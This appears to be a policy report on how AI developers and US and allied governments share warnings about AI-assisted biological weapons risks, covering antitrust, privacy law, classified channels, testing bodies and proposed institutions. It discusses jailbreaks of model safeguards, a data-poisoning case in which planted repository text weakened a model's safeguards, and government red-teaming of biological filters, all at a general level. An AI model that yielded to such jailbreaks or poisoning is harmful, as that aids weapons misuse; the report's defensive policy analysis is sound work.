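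Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging information can help them reach one. If two developers tell each other how well their unreleased models do on biological tests, each learns roughly how strong the other's next product will be, and perhaps that safety work will delay it. If both then postpone their releases, an investigator could suspect that they had agreed to do so, especially in a market with only a few large sellers.

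If six developers respond to warnings about users by agreeing to ban everyone on a shared list, a person on it could call this a boycott. The 2015 Act does not authorize boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, even when the rest of an exchange qualifies for its exemption. Developers would be safer if each decided for itself what to do about a user. DNA synthesis firms that warned each other about refused customers would face the same problem, and they would not have even an arguable claim to the exemption.

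Courts usually judge exchanges of technical information by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits, so a narrow exchange about safety would have a good chance of being found lawful. In a 2014 joint policy statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that technical threat information is very different from prices or business plans, and that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not cover what AI models can do. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included worked examples and safe zones. A group of companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though the department normally publishes its answer.

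### Do attacks on AI models need their own safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability. The argument for a new one is that the 2015 Act describes attacks on computers, but an attacker can defeat an AI model without breaking into a computer. In a jailbreak, for example, the attacker only types text into a service that he may be entitled to use.

Poisoned training data is another example. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Secretly changing how a model behaves fits the Act's concern with integrity better than most jailbreaks do. But the Act's definition of a threat excludes actions protected by the First Amendment, and someone who posts text on a public site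 may claim that protection.

The opposing argument is that the existing definition is already broad, since it covers any attribute of software or a process that could help defeat a security control. A judge might well include a weakness in a model's safeguards. OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver in September 2026, although doubts about antitrust law had limited what it and its rivals shared about model copying that spring. The broad reading is plausible for jailbreaks, but it does not cover capability scores or information about users who have attacked no system.

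The two bills that come closest to solving the problem address different parts of it. The Senate's proposed antitrust waiver would have covered biological threats. Section 1706 of the House defence bill would extend the 2015 Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's account of the section covers AI that companies use for cybersecurity and mentions no change to what counts as an indicator. If that is right, extending the Act would not change the legal protection for biological warnings.

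Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Perkins Coie notes that the Act's first lapse created legal ambiguities for companies in such centres. A new centre would therefore depend on the Act too, and the department cannot widen the Act's definition by creating one.

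Congress could add a short clause on the use of AI models to prepare weapons that could cause mass casualties. Warnings covered by the clause would need their own route into government, because the existing route would send every biological warning to seven federal bodies. Removing one company's legal risk would not justify spreading a dangerous detail that widely.

A new US safe harbour would still apply only within the United States. The Act's exemption covers only American antitrust laws, so developers that sell in Europe must also satisfy the competition authorities there. The Act also does not authorize companies to share with foreign powers, which include foreign governments. A developer that sent a jailbreak to the UK's AI Security Institute could therefore not rely on the Act, even if the jailbreak qualified as an indicator.

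### What a developer may reveal about its users

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, limits what companies that carry or store people's communications may voluntarily disclose. The limits depend on whether the company is disclosing the content of messages or records about the account, and on whether the recipient is a government agency.

| | To another company | To a US government agency |
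|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as a name or login address | Generally allowed | Needs an emergency, the user's consent, a legal order or another exception |
| Content of conversations | Needs consent or another exception | Needs an emergency, consent, a warrant or another exception |

A developer may generally give a suspicious user's name to a competitor but needs a legal ground to give it to the FBI. This is an odd result for biological warnings, and it arises because Congress wrote the law out of concern about government surveillance, not about companies sharing information with each other.

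Under the emergency exception, a provider may disclose content or records to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception would cover disclosures about someone who appeared to be about to release a toxin. It fits Anthropic's five cases much less well, since any danger in them was uncertain and probably distant. It also does not let the developer send the conversations to a competitor, even when the user has probably switched to that competitor.

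It is unclear how far the law applies to chatbots, which did not exist when Congress wrote it. A chatbot company might count as a provider of computer processing to the public. But the law protects content held by such a provider only if the provider may not use it for other purposes, and many AI companies reserve the right to read conversations for safety or training. Some conversations may therefore fall outside the law.

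Consent is the most practical solution. A developer can state in its terms that it may give conversations to other developers and to authorities when it suspects that someone is preparing a weapon. Vague wording, such as a promise to share data "as needed", is easier to challenge. Contracts with business customers need the same care because the 2015 Act does not override them. A developer that has promised a university to keep its researchers' conversations private may have to choose between keeping that promise and passing on a warning.

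The 2015 Act can override the Stored Communications Act because it permits the sharing of indicators despite other laws. But a user's identity would probably have to qualify as an indicator under "any other attribute" of a threat, a category that covers only what other laws do not forbid a company to disclose. The Stored Communications Act could therefore still restrict the sharing of a user's identity.

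### Closed meetings between industry and government

A company can warn an agency without forming a committee, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a standing group that advises the government to meet in public and make its records available. Companies would be unlikely to discuss a dangerous capability under those conditions.

For almost two decades, companies and officials could privately discuss weaknesses in essential services through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security had exempted from the open-meeting rules. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still send warnings to agencies, but they had lost the usual legal protection for discussing them together.

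ANCHOR-CI is CIPAC's successor, but restoring closed meetings would not by itself help with biological warnings. CIPAC was organized around the sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, and AI development is not one of them. A developer could take part as an information technology company, but the other participants would mostly know about networks. To be useful for biological warnings, ANCHOR-CI would need to admit AI developers and DNA synthesis firms, bring in officials who understand biology, and extend its exemption to talks about misuse that damages no infrastructure.

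## How do agencies pass warnings to companies and to each other?

Officials can send a company a written warning instead of holding a meeting. They do this routinely in cybersecurity but not for AI and biology. Agencies also need one another's permission to pass on many secrets, and permission is harder to get when the secret belongs to another country.

### How a cyber advisory is made

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts messages showing that a foreign group is breaking into hospital networks through a flaw in common software. The agency writes a secret report. Because careless use of the report would expose the intercept, the agency marks it for originator control, which means other agencies must ask before passing it on. The agency also writes a tear-line for readers without clearance.

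Most importantly, staff at CISA or the FBI then look for the same activity in unclassified sources, such as the records of a hospital that has already called the FBI, or a commercial security firm's data. If the attackers' addresses turn up there, officials can publish them based on that evidence without mentioning the intercept.

CISA sends its draft to the intelligence agency, which checks that every sentence could have come from a source other than the intercept. The agency may ask CISA to remove a date or make a phrase vaguer. The software's maker usually hears about the flaw before publication so that it can prepare a patch. Other agencies, sometimes including foreign ones, add their names. The finished advisory describes how the attackers work and lists addresses to block and steps to take. CISA can update it as more victims come forward.

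Agencies sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret so that they can exploit it. Under rules the White House published in 2017, agencies weigh their own use of a flaw against the danger to the public before deciding whether to tell the product's maker. A jailbreak could create the same conflict, because a spy agency might want to know how to get past a foreign model's safeguards. It is unclear whether the rules cover jailbreaks.

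### Why biology has no equivalent

Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote in July 2026 that government and industry had no ready-made way to share information about biological risks. Her reasons were that real cases are rare, that dual use makes them hard to interpret, and that much of what agencies know about people seeking biological weapons is highly classified.

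Unclassified evidence would also be much harder to find. A hacking group leaves traces in its victims' networks, where many organizations can find them, but someone asking a chatbot about a biological weapon has no victims yet and leaves traces in one developer's records. An agency that wants to corroborate its intelligence has to ask the developer to search for an alias or an email address. The developer then learns most of what it would have learned from a warning.

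An agency could therefore send a short private notice to a few companies instead of issuing a public advisory. The agency would need to tell them whom or what to look for, how reliable the information is, what to do if they find a match, and whom to call. The agency that supplied the intelligence would approve one paragraph rather than a long technical document. Each developer would need at least one person whom the agency could trust with the notice, and probably one with a security clearance for cases in which even a tear-line would reveal too much.

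A 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires US intelligence agencies to give warning when they have credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim, unless a warning would unduly endanger its sources. If a plotter were using an AI model to prepare a biological attack, the agency would have to warn any intended victims it could identify. The directive would not require it to warn the model's developer, which could close the plotter's account and hand over his conversations.

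### The FBI's contacts with industry

The FBI has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. US guidance tells DNA synthesis firms to call the nearest one about an order they cannot explain, and an AI developer could do the same. These coordinators are the closest thing to an existing channel for biological warnings, since they know both the subject and the local companies. However, most of the known information goes to the FBI. A coordinator can ask a firm about a customer, but there is no public sign of a standing arrangement for sending AI developers names or descriptions to look for.

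In June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president had directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the phrase describes partnerships for getting the most advanced models to national security staff quickly, which mainly concern buying AI rather than passing warnings to companies.

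Another clause of the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence. The partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and copying. Under this clause, an agency could warn a developer that spies were after its model weights. A warning that a terrorist was using the model would fit less easily, and the memorandum does not mention biology.

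The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system that the military depends on. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. This is sensible because a contract dispute should not stop warnings about weapons. But each exception must be reported to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and an official might hesitate to ask for one for a company that the White House dislikes.

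### What CAISI can tell a developer

CAISI tests models before release, so it is the part of government best placed to tell a developer about a flaw in its model. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI works with companies voluntarily and also works with the intelligence community. Its work covers jailbreaks and risks in biology and chemistry, and in early 2026 it was looking for biosecurity experts and structural biologists.

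CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to advise the companies on safety improvements. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that the companies fixed security problems after CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested their systems. It does not mention biology, but the companies' own posts do. OpenAI wrote that the British institute tested its safeguards against biological misuse and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic wrote that CAISI and the British institute attacked the filters it uses mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and that one of their findings led it to restructure the filters.

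These are the clearest public examples of a government body telling a company about a biological weakness and the company acting on it. The warnings worked because, as with the DNA screening repair, the recipient owned the flawed system, could fix it, and had agreed to the testing in advance. Each finding went only to the company whose model had failed. The public accounts do not show whether CAISI may tell one developer about a jailbreak it found in another's model, and a developer that has handed over an unreleased model would probably want a say in that.

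CAISI also chairs a group of agencies that test AI models together, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists chemical and biological security among the taskforce's subjects. The taskforce began in November 2024 with the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to jointly develop tests, attack the models and assess national security risks. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

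TRAINS solves part of the problem because it can get a worrying biological result to government biologists who understand it. But the FBI, which would have to visit a suspect, was not a founding member, and NIST does not name the agencies that joined later. NIST also has not described any way for the taskforce to warn companies based on its members' intelligence. The taskforce's legal basis has changed as well. NIST traced it to a national security memorandum that President Biden had signed a month earlier, and Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. NIST last gave an update on the taskforce in May 2026.

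### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a three-step process.

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
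2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence for new models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

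A model that was no better at hacking but much better at helping someone make a biological weapon would therefore not be covered. The order does not mention biology, and it does not name the Department of Health and Human Services or the FBI among the agencies that are to design the framework. Officials could still run biological tests on a covered model while they had it, if the developer agreed. CAISI can also test any model under its own agreements.

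The order also makes it harder to pass a finding on. Government access comes with nondisclosure requirements, which developers reasonably want. These work like originator control, with the company deciding who else may see its information. The government's test is classified. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer's staff might learn that their model had crossed the threshold without being allowed to see why.

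The order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles only software flaws. A White House official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said that industry and government engineers would decide which flaws mattered most and fix them, and that the clearinghouse would keep teams from duplicating each other's scans. The White House declined to name the companies taking part. A shared list of AI jailbreaks would benefit from the same coordination, since several companies are probably finding the same ones.

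### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

Ten days after signing the order, the government acted on a warning about a jailbreak that concerned hacking, not biology. The case shows what can happen when officials and a company do not have the same evidence. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026, was a version of it with added safeguards.

Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way past those safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic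 not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides described the events very differently.

| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia could use the models | The jailbreak revealed a few minor software flaws that people already knew about |
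| The evidence | Lutnick's letter cited the risk and the legal powers | The letter gave no details, and officials described the jailbreak only verbally |
| The company's conduct | Its "recklessness" over vulnerabilities damaged the government's trust | It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and UK governments and others |
| The remedy | A licence for every foreign user, on pain of criminal and civil penalties | The same standard would halt new releases across the industry |

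An unnamed senior official made the charge of recklessness in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), and Anthropic gave its version in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even reporters who had seen the letter described it differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared foreign military use. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, since an official can name the kind of risk a law covers without offering evidence of it.

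The central question was whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Anthropic said its own checks showed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The officials published no evidence. The government could have tested Anthropic's claim in a day or two by running the same task on several models. CAISI does this kind of work, but any role it had in the decision is not public.

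Both sides' complaints may also have been fair. Officials had just heard from a large company that a new model was dangerous, and they wanted a quick and serious response. Anthropic had a verbal description of something that looked minor, and a company that asks for proof in that position can easily appear dismissive.

Earlier cooperation did not prevent the dispute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were bound to exist. But the two sides do not seem to have agreed beforehand on which jailbreaks would justify withdrawing the model, or who would decide. Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that gives most weight to what an attacker gains beyond existing tools.

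Officials and Anthropic's technical staff then talked almost every day. In late June Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 30 June, 18 days after switching them off. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. Export-control lawyers doubted that the law Lutnick used applied, since users reach these models over the internet and nobody ships the models abroad.

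Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement is partly meant to let members tell each other about jailbreaks. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models and has invested in the company. It is unclear whether anyone at Amazon warned Anthropic first. Within two days the press had named Amazon as a source of the warning, which may make other companies hesitate to report flaws in a partner's model.

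All of this would have been harder if the jailbreak had been biological. Officials would have had better reasons to keep the details verbal. Anthropic could not have checked the claim by counting software flaws and would have needed biologists to judge whether the answers were dangerous. If officials had been right, spending 18 days arguing about evidence would have been much more serious than an interruption of the same length. In either case, an agreed independent tester with access to the jailbreak and to several companies' models could have settled the main question.

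### When the originator says no

Agencies also hold back warnings from each other. Originator control, which requires a recipient to get the originating agency's permission before passing information on, began as a way to protect sources. Agencies would share less without assurance that a careless colleague elsewhere won't reveal their secrets. But the rule can block a warning even when no one has decided to withhold it. The originator may be slow to answer, the request may reach someone who does not understand its urgency, or the recipient may not bother to ask.

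In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, had a visa for the United States. An FBI employee on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, but he needed the CIA's approval to send it. A manager there told him to wait, and the message was never sent. Investigators could not establish why the manager wanted to wait. The FBI began looking for Mihdhar only in late August 2001, about two weeks before he helped to hijack one of the planes on 11 September.

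A warning about AI and biology may need approval from several originators, because it might combine a conversation supplied by a developer, a CAISI test result covered by a nondisclosure agreement, and an NSA intercept. Any of them could refuse or delay approval. An agency could split the warning into parts that are approved separately, so that one refusal removes a sentence rather than the whole notice.

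Tear-lines reduce the problem, but the rules that require them apply to intelligence agencies and mostly don't cover CAISI or the health agencies. TRAINS could adopt two similar rules for its members. Whoever writes up a worrying biological result would also write a short version that any member could pass to the FBI or to an affected developer. If a member asked to share more and got no answer within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, a named senior official would have to decide. Treating silence as consent would be faster, but agencies that feared losing control of their secrets would probably share fewer of them.

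### What California and New York may pass on

Under some state laws, a state agency is the first to receive a warning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report certain events to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also sets rules for what the office may do with those reports.

| What the state receives | When | What may happen to it next |
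|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The office or the attorney general may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The law sets no special rule |
| Whistleblower report from a developer's employee | At any time | The same as for a critical safety incident |
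| Summary of a large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The office must limit access to staff who need to know |

The list of recipients leaves out other developers, DNA synthesis firms, other states and foreign governments. The office could perhaps issue a general alert in its own words under its emergency powers, but SB 53 does not set up a way to warn a second company that its model may have the same flaw. That warning would depend on a federal agency deciding to send it.

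When the office or the attorney general sends a report on, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to remove anything. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, but that exemption does not apply to a report held by the federal government, where the developer would have to rely on federal exemptions. The law also sets no limits on what recipients may do with a report. An office sending a biological report to the legislature should first write a short version, like an intelligence agency's tear-line, though the law does not require it.

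Most of the findings this report describes would never reach the office anyway. An event involving a biological weapon counts as a critical safety incident only if harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak caught in time, an alarming test score or a suspicious user would not count. Anthropic's report on the virus platform, for example, describes no harm that had already happened.

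The quarterly summaries are more promising, since a developer might use them to report how well an unreleased model did in biology. But the clause on onward sharing mentions only incident reports and whistleblower reports, so an official who read something alarming in a summary would have no provision setting out who else could see it. The need-to-know rule protects the developer's secrets, but it could also leave the finding with an office poorly equipped to judge it, unless the office has biologists or decides that a federal agency needs to know.

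New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mostly supervises banks and insurers. Legislators amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it appears to give the office similar discretion to pass reports to other parts of government. If so, it leaves the same gap, because the state would not tell other developers about the incident. The shorter deadline helps only if someone in the office knows which federal agency to call. A developer that reports one event to both states should give both reports the same reference number.

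### A federal reporting system

At the end of 2026, the federal government was designing its own system for early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, gave the job to Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders had told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, so he oversees the agencies that hold the secret part of many warnings.

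According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter raises the question of whether the law should require companies to report such events, and the group's subjects include biosecurity. A jailbreak of a biological safeguard would presumably count as such an event, but a finding about what a model can do, or about a user who needed no jailbreak, is harder to fit into a system for breaches and hacks. The group has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks that will cover biosecurity and dual use, and its recommendations are due in February 2027.

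Clayton said that the process should let companies and federal agencies identify harms and coordinate their responses (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He also wants a "candid and comprehensive" conversation between government and industry. So far, officials have described what companies must tell the government in much more detail than what the government will tell companies. After the Mythos dispute, a company might wonder whether reporting a jailbreak in its own model would bring help or an order to withdraw the model. Clear rules on what officials may do with a report would probably make companies more candid than a threat about late reports would.

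### Joint testing by Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have the most developed way of sharing AI findings across a border, because their institutes test the same models together. The institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and both tests included biological abilities. They continued this work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The institutes are known to have passed findings about biological safeguards to developers, but what they tell each other beyond the joint tests is not public. It is also unclear whether the British institute may share what it learns from an American company's unreleased model with British police or intelligence agencies.

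The June order on Mythos and Fable showed how easily this cooperation can be disrupted. Anthropic had worked with both governments to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Read literally, Lutnick's order barred the British testers, as foreign nationals, from using the model they had helped to test. They were among the few outsiders who could have checked whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared. Similar orders in future could include a sentence exempting allied testing bodies.

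When one government shares a secret with another, it keeps control over who else can see it, a rule known as originator control. A British official who learned from an American source that someone was using a French developer's model would need American permission to warn the French company.

Trump's June memorandum contains one clause on telling other countries about AI. In it, he asks the Director of National Intelligence to study foreign AI that threatens US security, and the State Department to plan how to share the results with allies. The clause could cover a foreign model that gives dangerous biological help, but not an American model with the same problem. Warning allies about a foreign model like this would be valuable if anyone could download it.

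### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which Britain announced in autumn 2026, will work only on biology. It will guard against AI-assisted weapons and use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is part of a £165 million national programme on AI and biosecurity. Google DeepMind is expected to give it trusted access to Gemini and to specialized scientific models.

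A laboratory with access to several companies' models could check whether a jailbreak or an alarming ability in one also appears in the others. The announcement apparently did not specify whom the lab would tell, and no finding is publicly known to have passed through it. The lab also has a possible conflict of interest, since up to two-thirds of its funding could come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it may have to criticize. A published rule that the lab will report any serious biological finding to the government, whichever company it concerns, would address most of that concern.

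### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks. Axios reported that the American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether the channel covers biological findings, and no warning is publicly known to have passed through it.

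The word "incident" suggests events such as an AI system breaking into another country's computers, where each side wants to know quickly that the other did not intend an attack. A biological case could be similar if it involved terrorists or a laboratory accident, since neither government wants an epidemic. Cases like Anthropic's are much less similar, because if a developer suspects scientists at a state institution of doing weapons research, a message to that state would warn the scientists and might reveal how the developer noticed them.

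Findings about models might be easier to exchange. If American testers discovered that a publicly downloadable model from a Chinese developer gave unusually dangerous biological help, the Chinese government would have as much reason as the American one to want the next version fixed. A warning could name the model and describe the general kind of answer it gave without including any of the answers. But a rival government would also learn from the warning that the model was worth exploring, so officials would want to decide in advance how much such a warning may contain.

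The two countries also belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and lets a member raise a concern with the others. Members have held only two formal consultative meetings under it, one requested by Cuba in 1997 and the other by Russia in 2022. Both dealt with accusations against the United States. A government that wanted to quietly warn another about a chatbot user would need a faster and far less public channel.

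## Who should run the channel, and who should be in it?

Nearly everyone who has written about AI warnings wants a standing channel between developers and government, but they disagree about who should run it. Candidates range from the companies' own association to an agency that could inspect their models and order changes. Most proposals cover AI risks in general, and only one gives priority to biology.

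### Six answers

The Frontier Model Forum would expand its existing information-sharing group, starting with other frontier developers and adding channels to governments as needed. In its view, companies speak candidly when they trust one another and expect no penalty. This would be cheap and quick because the members already have an agreement, and biological detail would stay with safety staff who can act on it. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Forum accepted that no single entity could manage the risks of AI systems operating specialized biological software. It called for stronger information sharing among developers, toolmakers, governments and researchers, but did not propose a body to run it.

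Hersman considers the Forum useful but argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified computers and cleared staff needed to exchange intelligence about weapons. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, which government and companies would govern jointly and which would begin with biology. Companies would learn which threats are real and could design their filters accordingly, while agencies would learn what misuse looks like inside the models. The centre would also test models with classified information and judge whether findings were too dangerous to publish. Clearances are slow and go only to US citizens, so she expects a small core of cleared experts, one-off briefings for a few others, and tear-lines (versions of intelligence reports with the sensitive details removed) for wider use. Government and companies would share the cost, partly by lending staff. To win companies'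 trust, she also proposes protection from liability and a ban on using the information they share to punish them.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would put the federal hub for AI risk information in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which they consider the natural place to collect classified threat reports. CAISI would add what it learns from companies and outside testers, and ODNI would warn agencies and industry through channels at different levels of classification. The memo also proposes a reserve of outside experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis. This would suit biology, where an agency may need a virologist urgently but rarely. Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a law that would make its position more secure.

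The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, prefers lighter measures. Its *Beyond Corporate Promises* recommends that agencies share intelligence with developers. If sharing the intelligence would expose a source, they should at least share good security practices. The Forum could act as the agencies' point of contact, saving each company some work. CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive sensitive reports and pass them to an agency able to respond. CSET believes that many of its measures need no new legal authority. It also warns that too much secrecy would prevent outsiders from responding and create mistrust abroad.

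*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that CAISI lead the government's work on AI risks. It would also include AI companies in the planned AI-ISAC, which the government had described mainly as a service for critical infrastructure. Companies would share information voluntarily, with legal protection, while the White House's science office prepared a plan to require sharing if that failed. The report argues for giving CAISI $59.2 million, partly for hiring. In its 2025 budget request, CAISI's parent agency listed a top salary of $164,000 for its AI evaluation work, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

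Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes relying on a legal duty instead of trust. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could examine the model and the developer's documents, and order every relevant developer to make the same repair. Of the six plans, only this one would require other companies to act on what one company had found.

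### What experts ranked highest

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists what would do most to improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper is mainly about protecting AI systems and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so it is only indirect evidence about sharing warnings of biological threats.

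Researchers from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects and scored the importance of each from one to five. The researchers converted scores of one to five into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a five counted ten times as much as a four, and averaged the results. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided importance by effort, then by one plus the number of existing efforts.

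The item that came second combines three projects that the participants had scored separately.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A body for sharing information across industry and government, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

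Intelligence sharing comes second, and companies cannot do it for themselves. The sharing body ranked seventh in importance. Its low cost-effectiveness suggests that the experts expected it to take a lot of effort, that many people were already working on it, or both.

The rankings are fragile. If one participant had given intelligence sharing a four instead of a five, its average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points, enough to drop it from second place to fifth or lower. Gekker and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from several of their recommendations, though they don't list information sharing among those. The exercise is evidence that a small, well-placed group wanted to hear more from intelligence agencies, but it is much weaker evidence about who should run the channel.

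### Should the law compel companies to share?

The Forum fears that near-misses would go unmentioned if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. Nuclear power offers some evidence against this. US operators must report many faults that harm nobody. Ortega cites a utility that notified the regulator in 2024 because a structure meant to contain radiation had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the plant would need it. But nuclear rules list reportable faults by type, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 regulators began stationing at least two inspectors at every plant. With AI, deciding whether a conversation about biology is suspicious takes judgement, and usually only the developer's own staff can see the conversation.

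A duty to report what they find also gives companies a reason not to look. Ortega sees a similar problem with national security cases, in which developers would want to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. The law would probably also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

The wording of the claims would matter a great deal in biology. If a developer claimed only that its model could not help a beginner make a biological weapon, none of Anthropic's five cases would have weakened that claim, because the users were trained scientists, and the company would have had nothing to report. The finding another developer most needed to hear about was the first virus platform finding, and it might not have weakened even a broader claim that the safeguards block dangerous requests, because the filter had apparently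 blocked every related exchange.

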